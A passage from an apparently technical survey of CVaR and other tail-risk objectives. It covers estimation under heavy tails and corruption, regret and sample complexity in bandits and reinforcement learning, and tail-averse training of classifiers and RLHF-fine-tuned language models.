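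For a million cases, e is about 0.001, ignoring logarithms. When the loss has a positive density at VaR, κ is 1 and the remainder at α = 0.05 is about 0.00002. When κ is 3, few losses lie near VaR, so the threshold may be off by 0.1, but the remainder is still only about 0.002. By Mulumudi and colleagues' own rates, the remainder always shrinks faster than the error from rare large losses, which is 0.2 here, although they call the remainder essential under heavy tails.

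A poorly determined threshold matters more for training. In the earlier system of ten equally likely losses, at α = 0.2, every threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 gives the same CVaR. If losses of 0.6 or more become even slightly more common, VaR jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 while CVaR barely changes. Cases with a loss of 0.6 then no longer exceed the threshold, so they don't contribute to gradient steps. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small changes to a distribution can cause such jumps when it has too little probability near VaR.

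### Changed distributions and corrupted data

Heavy tails also make a guarantee more fragile when conditions change after testing. Mulumudi and colleagues measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If the distance is v and both distributions satisfy the moment limit, CVaR can change by an amount of order

(1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · v^(λ/(1+λ))

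Suppose a system with no losses starts to lose 100 in one case per thousand. The distance between the old and new loss distributions is 0.001, M is 1 for λ = 0.5, and CVaR at α = 0.05 rises from 0 to 2. If losses were at most 1, the same distance could change CVaR by at most 0.02.

Corrupted records have a similar effect. If a fault replaces the worst 0.1% of records with zeros, the sample from the changed system looks perfect, and collecting more data in the same way will not reveal the CVaR of 2. Corruption can also raise the estimate, and a single false record can make the empirical CVaR meaningless if it is large enough.

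Mulumudi and colleagues propose an estimator for data in which an adversary has corrupted a fraction of the cases without knowing how the learner will divide them. For each candidate model and threshold, it works as follows:

1. Shuffle the cases and divide them into blocks.
2. Cap the Rockafellar–Uryasev loss of each case at a level B.
3. Average the capped losses within each block and take the median of the block averages.

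It then picks the model and threshold with the lowest median. The cap limits the effect of each false record, and the median is insensitive to a minority of badly corrupted blocks. The error is the usual heavy-tailed sampling error plus a term of the same form as the one for a change in distribution, with the corrupted fraction in place of v. With 0.1% corruption, the second term is again of order 2 and does not shrink with more data. With one corrupted case per million, it is 0.2, the same as the sampling error for a million cases.

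The method is impractical for large models because it searches a grid of parameter values whose size grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Mulumudi and colleagues consider it feasible only in low dimensions.

### One case can change the chosen model

Mulumudi and colleagues also show that a single observation can determine which of two models a developer picks, even when one is clearly better. Model A has zero loss in most cases and a heavy-tailed loss z in the rest. Model B's loss is higher by a fixed amount whenever z is positive, except when z is between n and 2n, where B's loss is lower by an amount proportional to n. Such cases are so rare that A has the lower true CVaR, by a margin that does not shrink as n grows. But if the sample contains exactly one such case and no larger z, B has the lower empirical CVaR. Replacing that case with a zero gives A the lower empirical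 CVaR.

The probability of drawing such a sample is at least a constant times n^(−λ)/(ln n)². For a million cases and λ = 0.5, this is about 5 in a million times the constant. The example is somewhat artificial because the range in which B does better moves as the sample grows, so it doesn't show that any fixed pair of models remains unstable. Still, the probability falls only as a power of n, whereas for bounded losses the chance of choosing the worse of two clearly separated models falls exponentially.

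This result conflicts with the full statement of the excess-risk bound, which adds ln(1/δ) to d ln n. If the bound depended on δ only through ln(1/δ), the probability of choosing the wrong model would have to fall exponentially in n. The mistake is in the proof, which caps the losses and then assumes the chosen model has the lowest empirical risk on the capped losses. The chosen model has the lowest empirical CVaR on the uncapped losses, and a single extreme loss can make these two models differ.

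Mulumudi and colleagues' bound for a fixed model has the same logarithm, which comes from a lemma about the sample mean. The lemma's proof derives a power of 1/δ, then cites known results for the logarithm. A numerical example shows that the logarithm is wrong for the ordinary empirical CVaR. Suppose a system has a loss of 630,000 with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹ and zero otherwise, which satisfies the assumption with M = 1 and λ = 0.5. Its true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.025. The loss appears in 0.2% of million-case samples, and the empirical CVaR is then at least 12.6. Under the fixed-model bound, the overestimate should exceed 0.79 in at most 0.1% of such samples.

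The logarithmic dependence on the bound's failure probability is correct for underestimates of CVaR, because capping the sampled losses can only lower the empirical CVaR, and the capped losses satisfy Bernstein's inequality. A safety guarantee for a fixed system therefore still holds. However, one extreme loss can make the best model look much riskier than it is and lead the developer to reject it.

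### What capping gains and what it hides

Training on capped losses restores the logarithm for both errors. Mulumudi and colleagues set the cap at B = (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)), the size of the rare loss that explains the rate. Apart from a term for the complexity of the class, the excess risk is then at most

(1/α) · (1/λ + √(8 ln(1/δ)) + (2/3) ln(1/δ)) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · n^(−λ/(1+λ))

With δ = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, this is 1.8. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 5.6 billion cases.

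The cap trades sampling error against hidden risk. The variance of the capped loss is at most M·B^(1−λ), so a lower cap makes the estimate steadier. But the capped CVaR can fall short of the true one by up to M/(αλB^λ). For a million cases, M = 1, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05:

| Cap B | Standard deviation of the estimate at a fixed threshold, at most | CVaR hidden by the cap, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 4 |
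| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

Capping losses at a fixed value omits the part above the cap from the risk estimate, and drawing more cases does not reduce the omitted amount. That amount shrinks to zero if the cap grows with the sample size n. Without a moment assumption, the omitted amount can be arbitrarily large.

A harm score between 0 and 1 puts a fixed cap on losses if its designer gives the top score to every outcome beyond some severity. Training on such a score does not favor preventing the worst of those outcomes over the mildest, because they all get the same score. A bound on the capped CVaR still limits how often losses reach the cap, but not how large those losses are.

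## What does it cost to learn a tail objective by trial and error?

In the settings so far, the learner could not influence which cases it saw. In trial-and-error learning, it observes only the losses from the actions it chooses, so it must take an action many times to learn how often that action fails. If the trials happen in the real world, it also incurs those losses.

### Repeated choices between risky actions

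The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit. In each of K rounds, a learner chooses one of A actions and observes the loss of that action only. Each action has a fixed but unknown loss distribution. Regret measures how much worse the learner does than if it had chosen the best action in every round. With a CVaR objective, the regret of one round is the CVaR of the chosen action minus that of the best action, and the total regret is the sum over all rounds.

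An optimistic algorithm subtracts an error allowance from each action's empirical CVaR and picks the action with the lowest result. The allowance is larger for actions with few trials, so the algorithm keeps trying them until the data show whether their CVaR is low. Thompson sampling instead keeps a probability distribution over each action's possible loss distributions. In each round, it randomly draws one loss distribution per action and picks the action whose draw has the lowest CVaR. Draws vary more for actions with few trials, so the algorithm still picks those actions in some rounds.

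Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) prove in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that no algorithm can keep worst-case regret below order √(AK/α) over K rounds with A actions. This rate follows from the number of samples needed to estimate CVaR. To tell apart actions whose CVaRs differ by ε, a learner has to try each about 1/(αε²) times, which takes A/(αε²) rounds in all. With fewer rounds, it cannot reliably avoid a regret of order ε per round. Setting K = A/(αε²) gives ε = √(A/(αK)), so the total regret over K rounds is of order Kε = √(AK/α).

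With 10 actions, a million rounds and α = 0.01, the regret is of order 32,000, or 0.032 per round. For the mean loss, it would be a tenth of that. Wang and colleagues match this rate up to logarithmic factors with an optimistic algorithm that uses Bernstein's inequality to set its allowance for uncertainty. With Hoeffding's inequality, the regret bound would be ten times larger in this example.

A learner can have low regret and still incur severe losses while learning, because regret averages the CVaRs of the chosen actions, and that average can be far below the CVaR of the losses the learner incurs. Suppose one action never has a loss, another always loses 1, and the learner picks the bad one in 1% of rounds. Its regret is only 0.01 per round, but at α = 0.01 the CVaR of its losses, which is the average of the worst 1%, is 1.

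### Identifying the safest action

In a simulation, losses do no harm, and only the number of trials matters. Best-arm identification asks how many trials a learner needs to name the best action with probability at least 1 − δ. Agrawal and colleagues show that for CVaR any method needs, on average, at least

ln(1/(4δ)) / V

trials, where V measures how fast the evidence can accumulate. Suppose the learner gives each action a a share t_a of the trials. To be sure of its answer, it has to rule out every alternative set of loss distributions in which a different action is best. The evidence against one alternative grows, per trial, by the sum over actions of t_a times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and alternative distributions. V is this sum for the alternative that is hardest to rule out, with the shares chosen to make it as large as possible.

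If two pass-or-fail actions fail in 0.5% and 0.7% of trials, their CVaRs at α = 0.01 are 0.5 and 0.7. The hardest alternatives give both actions a failure probability of about 0.6%. V is then about 0.000084, and 95% confidence requires at least 19,000 trials. At α = 0.1, actions with the same CVaRs fail in 5% and 7% of trials, and the minimum falls to about 1,800.

Agrawal and colleagues' algorithm treats each action's observed loss distribution as the true one, after a small adjustment to satisfy the assumed moment limit. It computes the best share of trials for each action under those distributions and divides the next trials accordingly, with a few forced trials of every action. As δ approaches zero, the expected number of trials matches the lower bound, including the constant. At an ordinary confidence level such as 95%, the algorithm may need more trials than the bound. Recomputing the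 shares after every trial is slow, but a version that recomputes them only about ln n times in n trials is still optimal up to a constant factor.

For some one-parameter families of distributions, the action with the lowest mean loss also has the lowest CVaR. If the losses are known to belong to such a family, a learner can find that action with ordinary methods for the mean.

### Two ways to measure the tail of a sequence

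A Markov decision process models a series of decisions using a set of S states. In each state, the learner picks an action, incurs a loss, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an episode is one run of H steps. In reinforcement learning, the learner must find a good policy without knowing the probabilities in advance. Papers in this field usually use rewards instead of losses, so the tail consists of the lowest rewards. The two formulations are equivalent with the signs reversed.

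Static CVaR is the CVaR of an episode's total loss. Iterated CVaR applies the tail average at every step, working backward from the end, so the value of a state is its immediate loss plus the CVaR of the next state's value, taken over the possible next states.

The two can favor different policies. Suppose a delivery drone can take a long route, which always costs 0.3, or a short one. On the short route it meets strong wind with probability 0.1, and in strong wind it crashes with probability 0.1, for a loss of 1. If it doesn't crash, the short route costs nothing. At α = 0.1:

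| Route | Mean loss | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Short | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The short route ends in a crash on 1% of flights, so its static CVaR, the average loss over the worst 10% of flights, is 0.1. Iterated CVaR is calculated backward, starting from the strong-wind state. The worst tenth of outcomes there are all crashes, so that state has a value of 1. At the start of the flight, the worst tenth of next states all have strong wind, so the value there is also 1. Static CVaR therefore favors the short route, and iterated CVaR favors the long one.

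Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, consider static CVaR suitable for fields like finance, where bad situations raise costs but are not fatal. They recommend iterated CVaR where catastrophic states are unacceptable, as when flying an unmanned helicopter near workers. In the drone example, though, much of the difference comes from how rare a tail each measure covers. Iterated CVaR covers the worst tenth of the worst tenth, or 1% of flights, and static CVaR at α = 0.01 would also give the short route a value of 1.

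Iterated CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose the first step leads with probability 0.1 to a guaranteed loss of 0.5, and otherwise to a state with a 1 in 90 chance of losing 1. At α = 0.1, the iterated CVaR is 0.5, because the worst tenth of first steps all lead to the guaranteed loss. The static CVaR is 0.55, because the worst tenth of episodes consists of the 1% that lose 1 and another 9% that lose 0.5. Keeping iterated CVaR below a limit therefore does not guarantee that the static CVaR of the total loss is below it.

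Iterated CVaR does bound the expected total loss when conditions change. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) applies the dual form of CVaR at each step. Iterated CVaR is then the highest expected total loss that can result if every next state, at every step, may become up to 1/α times as likely as before.

### The remaining budget

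Under iterated CVaR, a policy that depends only on the current state and step can be optimal, but under static CVaR the best action can also depend on the loss accumulated so far in the episode. In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott showed that one extra variable is enough to track that loss.

Their method follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which penalizes only the part of the total loss above a threshold η. The learner starts each episode with a budget of η and subtracts every loss from it. If the budget is negative at the end, the amount below zero is the excess loss. For a fixed η, minimizing the expected excess is an ordinary expected-loss problem if the state includes the remaining budget, and the learner can solve it backward from the last step. It then picks the η that minimizes η + (expected excess)/α.

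For example, let η be 0.4, and suppose the last step offers a choice between a certain loss of 0.2 and a gamble that loses 0.6 with probability 0.25. If the whole budget is left, the certain loss causes no overspend and the gamble causes 0.05 on average, so the certain loss is better. If nothing is left, every loss is overspend, and the gamble is better because its mean loss is 0.15.

The budget can take any value in a range, so practical algorithms round it. The charge also arrives only at the end of the episode, so the learner gets little feedback along the way. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) shows that this late feedback comes from the formulation, not from static CVaR itself, and gives an exact reformulation that spreads the information over the steps. It also proves that, under standard assumptions, a version of Q-learning (a common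 algorithm that updates its estimate of each action's value after every step) converges when applied to the reformulated problem.

*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses this kind of enlarged state for static risk measures in general. For a task of T steps, the sample size its method needs to estimate the lowest achievable risk to within ε grows as T³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and holding the other constants fixed.

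### Regret bounds for static CVaR

Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bounds for static CVaR, as part of a result for a wider class of risks. Wang and colleagues then improved the rate and proved a lower bound. If the total loss of an episode is between 0 and 1, the regret over K episodes is, in the worst case, at least of order

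√(SAK/α)

This is the bandit rate with SA in place of A, as if the learner faced a separate bandit problem in each state. Wang and colleagues' algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors if the total loss has a suitably continuous distribution. Without that condition, their bound is √(SAK)/α.

The general bound can be too loose to be useful. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 million episodes and α = 0.01, the better rate gives a regret of order 0.1 per episode, while the general bound gives 1, the largest possible loss.

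Continuity matters because the learner has to estimate the threshold η, and the better rate requires that few episodes exceed it. If many episodes have the same total loss, a small error in η can put all of them above it. Pass-or-fail losses always have this problem. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) removes the continuity condition from the leading term, which is now √(SAK/α) for any distribution of total losses. The remaining terms still grow as 1/α, but they matter less as the number of episodes increases.

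These bounds are useless when the states are images or texts, because S is then too large. Function approximation replaces the table of states with a model that generalizes between similar states. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues studied static CVaR in low-rank processes, where a limited number of features determine the transition probabilities. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) gives a more general method. It uses the budget variable to turn the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning, for which algorithms with function approximation already exist. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* also covers this reduction for general model classes.

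*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers a learner that observes no losses, only comparisons between its episodes and one fixed reference episode. Some of these comparisons are corrupted. Using a reference doesn't change the regret, because subtracting the reference episode's reward shifts every policy's CVaR by the same amount.

### Rare states under iterated CVaR

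For iterated CVaR, the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose each state in a chain leads to the next with probability α and otherwise to a harmless outcome, and only the last state offers a choice that matters. At every step, iterated CVaR counts only the worst fraction α of next states, so the value at the start depends entirely on the choice at the end of the chain. But the learner reaches the last of H states in only a fraction α^(H−1) of episodes. With α = 0.1 and six states, only one episode in 100,000 provides any information about the choice.

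Du and colleagues prove that, for some processes, any method needs at least order

A/(α^(H−1)ε²)

episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. With 10 actions, α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and six steps, this is about 100 million. Five more steps multiply the number by 100,000. The regret is at least of order √(AK/α^(H−1)) for the same reason. Static CVaR avoids this because its dual form can make an episode at most 1/α times as likely as before, whereas iterated CVaR applies a factor of up to 1/α at each step.

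The exponential regret arises only if a process has states that rare. Let w be the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any state. If w is larger than α^(H−1), Du and colleagues' lower bound on the regret is of order H√(AK/(αw)) instead. Their algorithm adds a bonus to its estimates for rarely visited state–action pairs so that it returns to them. Its regret grows as √K, like the lower bounds, and also depends on the smaller of 1/√w and 1/√α^(H−1). In 2023 Chen and colleagues extended the theory of iterated CVaR to function approximation.

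### Learning from a simulator

A simulator that can start from any state removes the cost of reaching rare ones. Deng and colleagues study this case for processes that never end, where each step multiplies later losses by a discount factor γ below 1. The quantity 1/(1−γ) then acts as an effective horizon, and if each step costs at most 1, it is also the largest possible total loss. To find a policy within ε of the best, their method needs at most order

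SA/((1−γ)⁴α²ε²)

samples, apart from logarithms. They also prove that any method needs at least order

(1−γα)SA/((1−γ)⁴αε²)

in the worst case. Neither number is exponential in the horizon. For 1,000 state–action pairs, γ = 0.9, α = 0.01 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest total loss, the bounds are about 100 billion and 1 billion. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about a million. If α is at least γ, iterated CVaR costs no more than the ordinary objective, but it then averages over most of the outcomes.

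Deng and colleagues' bounds differ by a factor of about 1/α when α is small. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, state a lower bound that grows as 1/α² and conclude that this is the correct dependence. If they are right, learning iterated CVaR would take more samples than the 1/α dependence of one-shot estimation suggests, even with a simulator.

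However, Mortensen and Talebi's proof contains an error. It compares an action that leads to a bad state with probability (1−α)/2 to actions for which this probability is slightly lower. When α is small, these probabilities are all far larger than α, so the worst fraction α of outcomes are all bad whichever action is taken. The actions therefore have the same CVaR, but the proof requires their CVaRs to differ. The choice of (1−α)/2 also violates the paper's own condition that the bad state have a probability of at most α whenever α is below 1/3. With a permitted probability such as α/2, the same proof gives a lower bound that grows as 1/α.

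A short argument shows that 1/α is in fact enough when the horizon is fixed. Let V* be the true values of the states under the best policy. V* does not depend on the sample, so estimating its CVaR over N simulated next states is a one-shot problem. Since V* is at most 1/(1−γ), the error is of order

(1/(1−γ)) · √(1/(αN))

apart from logarithms. These errors accumulate over the steps by a factor of at most 1/(1−γ), which bounds the error in the estimated values. A lemma in Mortensen and Talebi's paper shows that a policy based on estimated values falls short of the best by at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the error in those values. The total number of samples is therefore at most of order

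SA/((1−γ)⁶αε²)

This result and Deng and colleagues' lower bound together settle the dependence on α for a fixed γ. Their upper bound has a factor of 1/α² because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare losses. The new bound is smaller than theirs when α is below (1−γ)². The correct dependence on the effective horizon is still unknown when α is small.

### The worst possible path

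As α approaches zero, iterated CVaR becomes the largest total loss that can occur. Mortensen and Talebi prove that no fixed number of samples is always enough to learn this objective, because an action may lead to disaster with a probability too small to detect. They also show that, apart from the mean, iterated optimized certainty equivalents are learnable exactly when the penalty function φ is finite everywhere. CVaR and the entropic risk meet this condition, but the sample size in Mortensen and Talebi's bound for the entropic risk grows exponentially with the effective horizon.

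The worst case becomes learnable if every possible transition has probability at least p_min. The learner then needs to know only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. Deng and colleagues show that, for any α up to p_min, a learner with a simulator needs on the order of SA/p_min samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that this many are enough. If SA, the number of state–action pairs, is 1,000 and p_min is 10⁻⁶, this is about a billion samples.

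Du and colleagues give an algorithm that needs no simulator and whose total regret stops growing after enough episodes. It assumes that transitions it has never seen do not happen, so it can only underestimate how bad an action is. If it picks an action because of such an error, it keeps taking that action until the missing transition appears. But it cannot easily tell when it has finished learning, because an unseen transition may be rare or impossible.

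### Estimating a policy's tail from another policy's records

If running a policy is safe, a developer can estimate its static CVaR from independent episodes, as for any fixed system. For a process that never ends, Thoppe and colleagues cut each episode off after T steps. If losses are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is γ, the omitted discounted loss is at most γ^T/(1−γ), or about 0.01 for γ = 0.9 and T = 66. The number of observed steps needed to estimate CVaR to within ε grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which matches their lower bound.

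If a new policy might be dangerous to run, the developer may have only records from an older one. Off-policy estimation weights each recorded episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, use these weights to estimate the whole distribution of total losses, from which a developer can compute CVaR or any other risk measure. If W is the average squared weight, the error in the estimated distribution function is of order √(W/n) for n episodes. They prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor when n is large.

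W can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one always takes a particular action. W then doubles at every step and reaches 1,024 after ten. Of a million recorded ten-step episodes, only about 980 match the new policy's actions at every step, and about 10 of those are among the new policy's worst 1%.

Huang and colleagues also consider estimating the share of losses above a threshold directly, instead of subtracting the share below it from 1. The direct estimate is much more precise in the tail. In this example, when 1% of the new policy's episodes exceed the threshold, subtraction has a standard error of about 0.032, more than three times the share being estimated. The direct estimate has a standard error of about 0.003, because only episodes above the threshold contribute to it.

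Their main improvement is a doubly robust estimator, which predicts the distribution of the remaining loss from a model of the environment and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. In their experiments, it had much lower error than weighting alone. Its variance also reaches a theoretical minimum in certain cases where the model is correct. For rare failures, though, the model has to predict events that hardly appear in the old policy's records.

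## Does training on a tail objective lower a model's tail risk?

A uniform bound holds for every model in the class, whether a developer chose it by minimizing the empirical CVaR or the mean loss, so it does not show whether CVaR training gives a safer model than ordinary training. The excess-risk bound is more informative because it limits how much the CVaR minimizer's tail risk can exceed that of the best model in the class. But that limit is often so loose that an ordinarily trained model could still have much lower tail risk. Most of the question has to be settled by experiment, though theory shows that CVaR training gains nothing in a few cases.

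### Classifiers that are either right or wrong

With a pass-or-fail loss, CVaR is the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. The classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest CVaR, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. They also conclude that the two objectives have the same minimizers if the lowest error rate is below α. If every classifier in the class errs on at least a fraction α of cases, they all have a CVaR of 1, so CVaR cannot be used to rank them.

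Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) had already proved a similar result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for objectives that take the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a given f-divergence of the original.

Developers usually train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logarithmic loss, so the equivalence does not apply directly. Hu and colleagues show that using a substitute doesn't help much. If the class contains every possible classifier and data are unlimited, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate is still among the solutions of worst-case training with the common substitutes. With limited data and a limited class, any point where worst-case training of a binary classifier can settle is also a point where ordinary training with a steeper loss can settle. The slope of the steeper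 loss is the slope of the original loss multiplied by a factor that never decreases as the original loss grows.

For CVaR, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the steeper loss explicitly. Once the threshold η is fixed, training minimizes the mean of (L − η)₊, which ignores cases with losses below η. This can lower the tail average of the substitute loss without reducing errors. It also makes training more sensitive to outliers, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification. They suggest using assumptions about how the data are likely to change to narrow the set of allowed reweightings.

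### Randomized ensembles

Zhai and colleagues instead propose picking one of several classifiers at random for each case. Suppose five classifiers are each 90% accurate and no two misclassify the same case. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. With random selection, each case has at most a 20% chance of being misclassified, so the CVaR of the cases' average losses is 0.2.

The overall error rate is still 10%. If a tester recorded the actual loss on each case, the CVaR would again be 1. Random selection spreads the errors over more cases, which helps if the aim is to spare anyone a near-certain mistake, but it does not reduce the number of accidents. In this example, a majority vote of the five classifiers would be right on every case, so a deterministic rule can do better than random selection.

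The training algorithm builds the ensemble one network at a time, giving more weight to cases that earlier networks got wrong. It then sets the selection probabilities to minimize CVaR on validation data. Zhai and colleagues tested it on three image datasets and one of criminal records, with 50 or 100 networks per ensemble. At small α, the ensembles had a much lower test CVaR, measured on average losses, than a single ordinarily trained network. At large α, the algorithm put almost all the probability on the first network, which it had trained in the ordinary way.

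The ensembles achieved the lower CVaR partly by making more mistakes on the majority of cases. People can also exploit the random choice of classifier. A rejected credit card applicant, for example, could reapply until the system picked one that approved the application.

### Perfect fits and outliers

Many neural networks can classify every training case correctly. Their training CVaR is then zero at every α, so it cannot distinguish between them. For example, if two such networks fail on 0.1% and 1% of new cases, their true CVaRs at α = 0.01 are 0.1 and 1. Zhai and colleagues credit this objection to Sagawa and colleagues. A substitute loss such as the logarithmic loss never reaches zero, so CVaR training continues to reduce the largest remaining training losses, but those losses may have little to do with the new cases on which the network will fail.

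Wrong labels cause the opposite problem, because they leave large losses that training should not reduce. If 1% of training labels are wrong and the model handles all the other cases well, the worst 1% consists of the mislabelled cases. CVaR training at α = 0.01 then uses only those cases. Lee and colleagues describe a method for mislabelled data that does the reverse. It trains two networks side by side, each only on the cases where the other has the lowest losses.

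Zhai and colleagues recommend DORO, an algorithm that discards a share of the highest-loss cases in each batch before training on the rest of the tail. But if real disasters are as rare as recording errors, DORO will discard them too, because the size of a loss does not indicate whether it is real.

### An early experiment on images

In 2020, Lee and colleagues compared three ways to train ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The first minimized the mean loss. The second minimized the CVaR of each batch of 100 photographs, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The third minimized the mean plus λ times the standard deviation of the loss, with λ = 0.5 or 1. Each run lasted 100 passes through the data, and the results are averages over ten runs.

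After about 40 passes through the training data, the networks trained on batch CVaR did worse on CVaR than ordinarily trained networks. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to over-training, and note that Curi and colleagues had also seen CVaR methods do worse than ordinary training in several settings. The networks trained with the variance penalty matched or beat the CVaR-trained networks at their best point, and gave much more stable results.

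At α = 0.2, CVaR can exceed the mean by up to two standard deviations, so a λ of 0.5 or 1 was too small to make the objective an upper bound on CVaR. The penalty's advantage there probably came from regularization, which discouraged the network from fitting the training data too closely. The experiment also tested only mild tails, since even α = 0.2 covers a fifth of all photographs.

Later work was less discouraging, since CVaR training did reduce the largest losses in Mehta and colleagues' test on wildlife photographs.

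### Fine-tuning language models on the worst responses

More recent work applies tail objectives to language models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In standard RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to increase its average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Two of the obstacles for classifiers are weaker here. Rewards vary in degree, so the model with the best mean may not have the best tail. The language model also generates new responses at every step, so it cannot run out of bad examples by fitting a fixed set of outputs.

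Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, begin with ordinary RLHF so that the model learns what good responses look like, then gradually restrict each update to the responses with the lowest rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to complete film reviews positively and to continue toxic text without toxicity. On the most negative film-review prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.47 after supervised fine-tuning on positive reviews, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The risk-averse version also reduced toxicity more than ordinary RLHF did on both toxicity tasks. Its text was slightly less fluent, with perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text) rising from 44.3 to 47.4 on the film reviews.

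These scores average over the worst prompts, not the worst responses, so they do not measure the CVaR of the model's output. A higher score also does not always mean a better response. For example, when one prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, the risk-averse model continued by calling the acting fantastic.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, provide a more direct test. They used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train separate copies of Pythia-70M, another small model, at different tail levels, and measured the CVaR of each copy at other levels. The table converts some of their results to losses, so lower numbers are better:

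| Task and level at which CVaR is measured | Trained at α = 0.1 | Trained at α = 0.5 | Trained at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, worst 20% | 0.105 | 0.174 | 0.292 |
| Toxicity, worst 80% | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.094 |
| Negative sentiment, worst 20% | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Negative sentiment, worst 80% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Harm score, worst 20% | −8.5 | −5.8 | −5.6 |
| Harm score, worst 80% | −9.1 | −9.1 | −8.7 |

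Training at α = 0.1 improved results in the worst fifth on all three tasks compared with training at α = 0.9, which is close to ordinary RLHF. On the film-review task, it may have worsened results at the 80% level, but the standard deviation across the five runs was about 0.25, so that difference could be chance. The differences in the worst fifth for toxicity and harm are much larger than the variation between runs.

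Liu and colleagues also built a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can change the tail level without retraining. At tail levels it had not trained on, it performed nearly as well as models trained specifically for those levels. For example, its toxicity in the worst fifth was 0.105, compared with 0.104 for a model trained for that level. They repeated the tests on larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

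Their objective takes the CVaR of the responses to each prompt and averages it over prompts, so one dangerous prompt may barely change it. Suppose a chatbot always responds harmfully to one prompt in 100 and never to the others. If a harmful response has a loss of 1 and a harmless one a loss of 0, the average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 0.01, but the CVaR over all responses at α = 0.01 is 1.

The scorer used in training also produced the numbers in the table. If it wrongly rates a harmful response as safe, that response drops out of the tail in both training and testing. Liu and colleagues therefore had a separate language model compare responses, and it rated their single model about equal to the dedicated copies. That comparison counts how often each model's response is safer, so it doesn't measure how bad the worst responses are.

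### Constraints on quantiles and whole distributions

A developer can also constrain quantiles of the reward distribution instead of minimizing CVaR. Quantile-Guided Alignment, which Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Expectations*, lets users request an improvement at any quantile, for one reward or several rewards together, and enforces the request by adding terms to the reward. In tests on conversation and code generation, it significantly improved quality in the chosen tails while maintaining overall performance. But a quantile constraint only constrains VaR, so it does not limit how bad the responses beyond the quantile are.

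*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a new model's whole distribution of harm costs with that of a reference model. If the new model's cost is no higher at any quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance, then none of its spectral risks is higher either. The paper's method, RAD, maximizes helpfulness under a looser constraint. The cost reductions at the quantiles where the new model is better, weighted as the developer chooses, must add up to at least a set amount, which was 10 in the experiments.

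The total leaves out the quantiles where the new model is worse. With CVaR weights, a model could cut the cost by 20 in half of the tail and raise it by 100 in the other half. The total would be 10, which satisfies the constraint, but CVaR would rise by 40. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires such increases to vanish, and report that the increases typically approach zero by the end of training.

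They trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harm. The main baseline was Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost. By the trained cost model's scores, 55% of responses were safe after supervised fine-tuning alone. The table compares seven versions of RAD with Safe RLHF, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Safe responses | Reduction in the version's own weighted risk | HarmBench wins and losses |
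|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| CVaR weights | 97% | 57 ± 10 | 29% and 25% |
| Exponential weights | 96% | 22 ± 10 | 28% and 20% |
| Wang weights | 96% | 28 ± 15 | 25% and 26% |
| Power weights | 96% | 9 ± 9 | 30% and 21% |
| Linear weights | 94% | −0.5 ± 12 | 34% and 29% |
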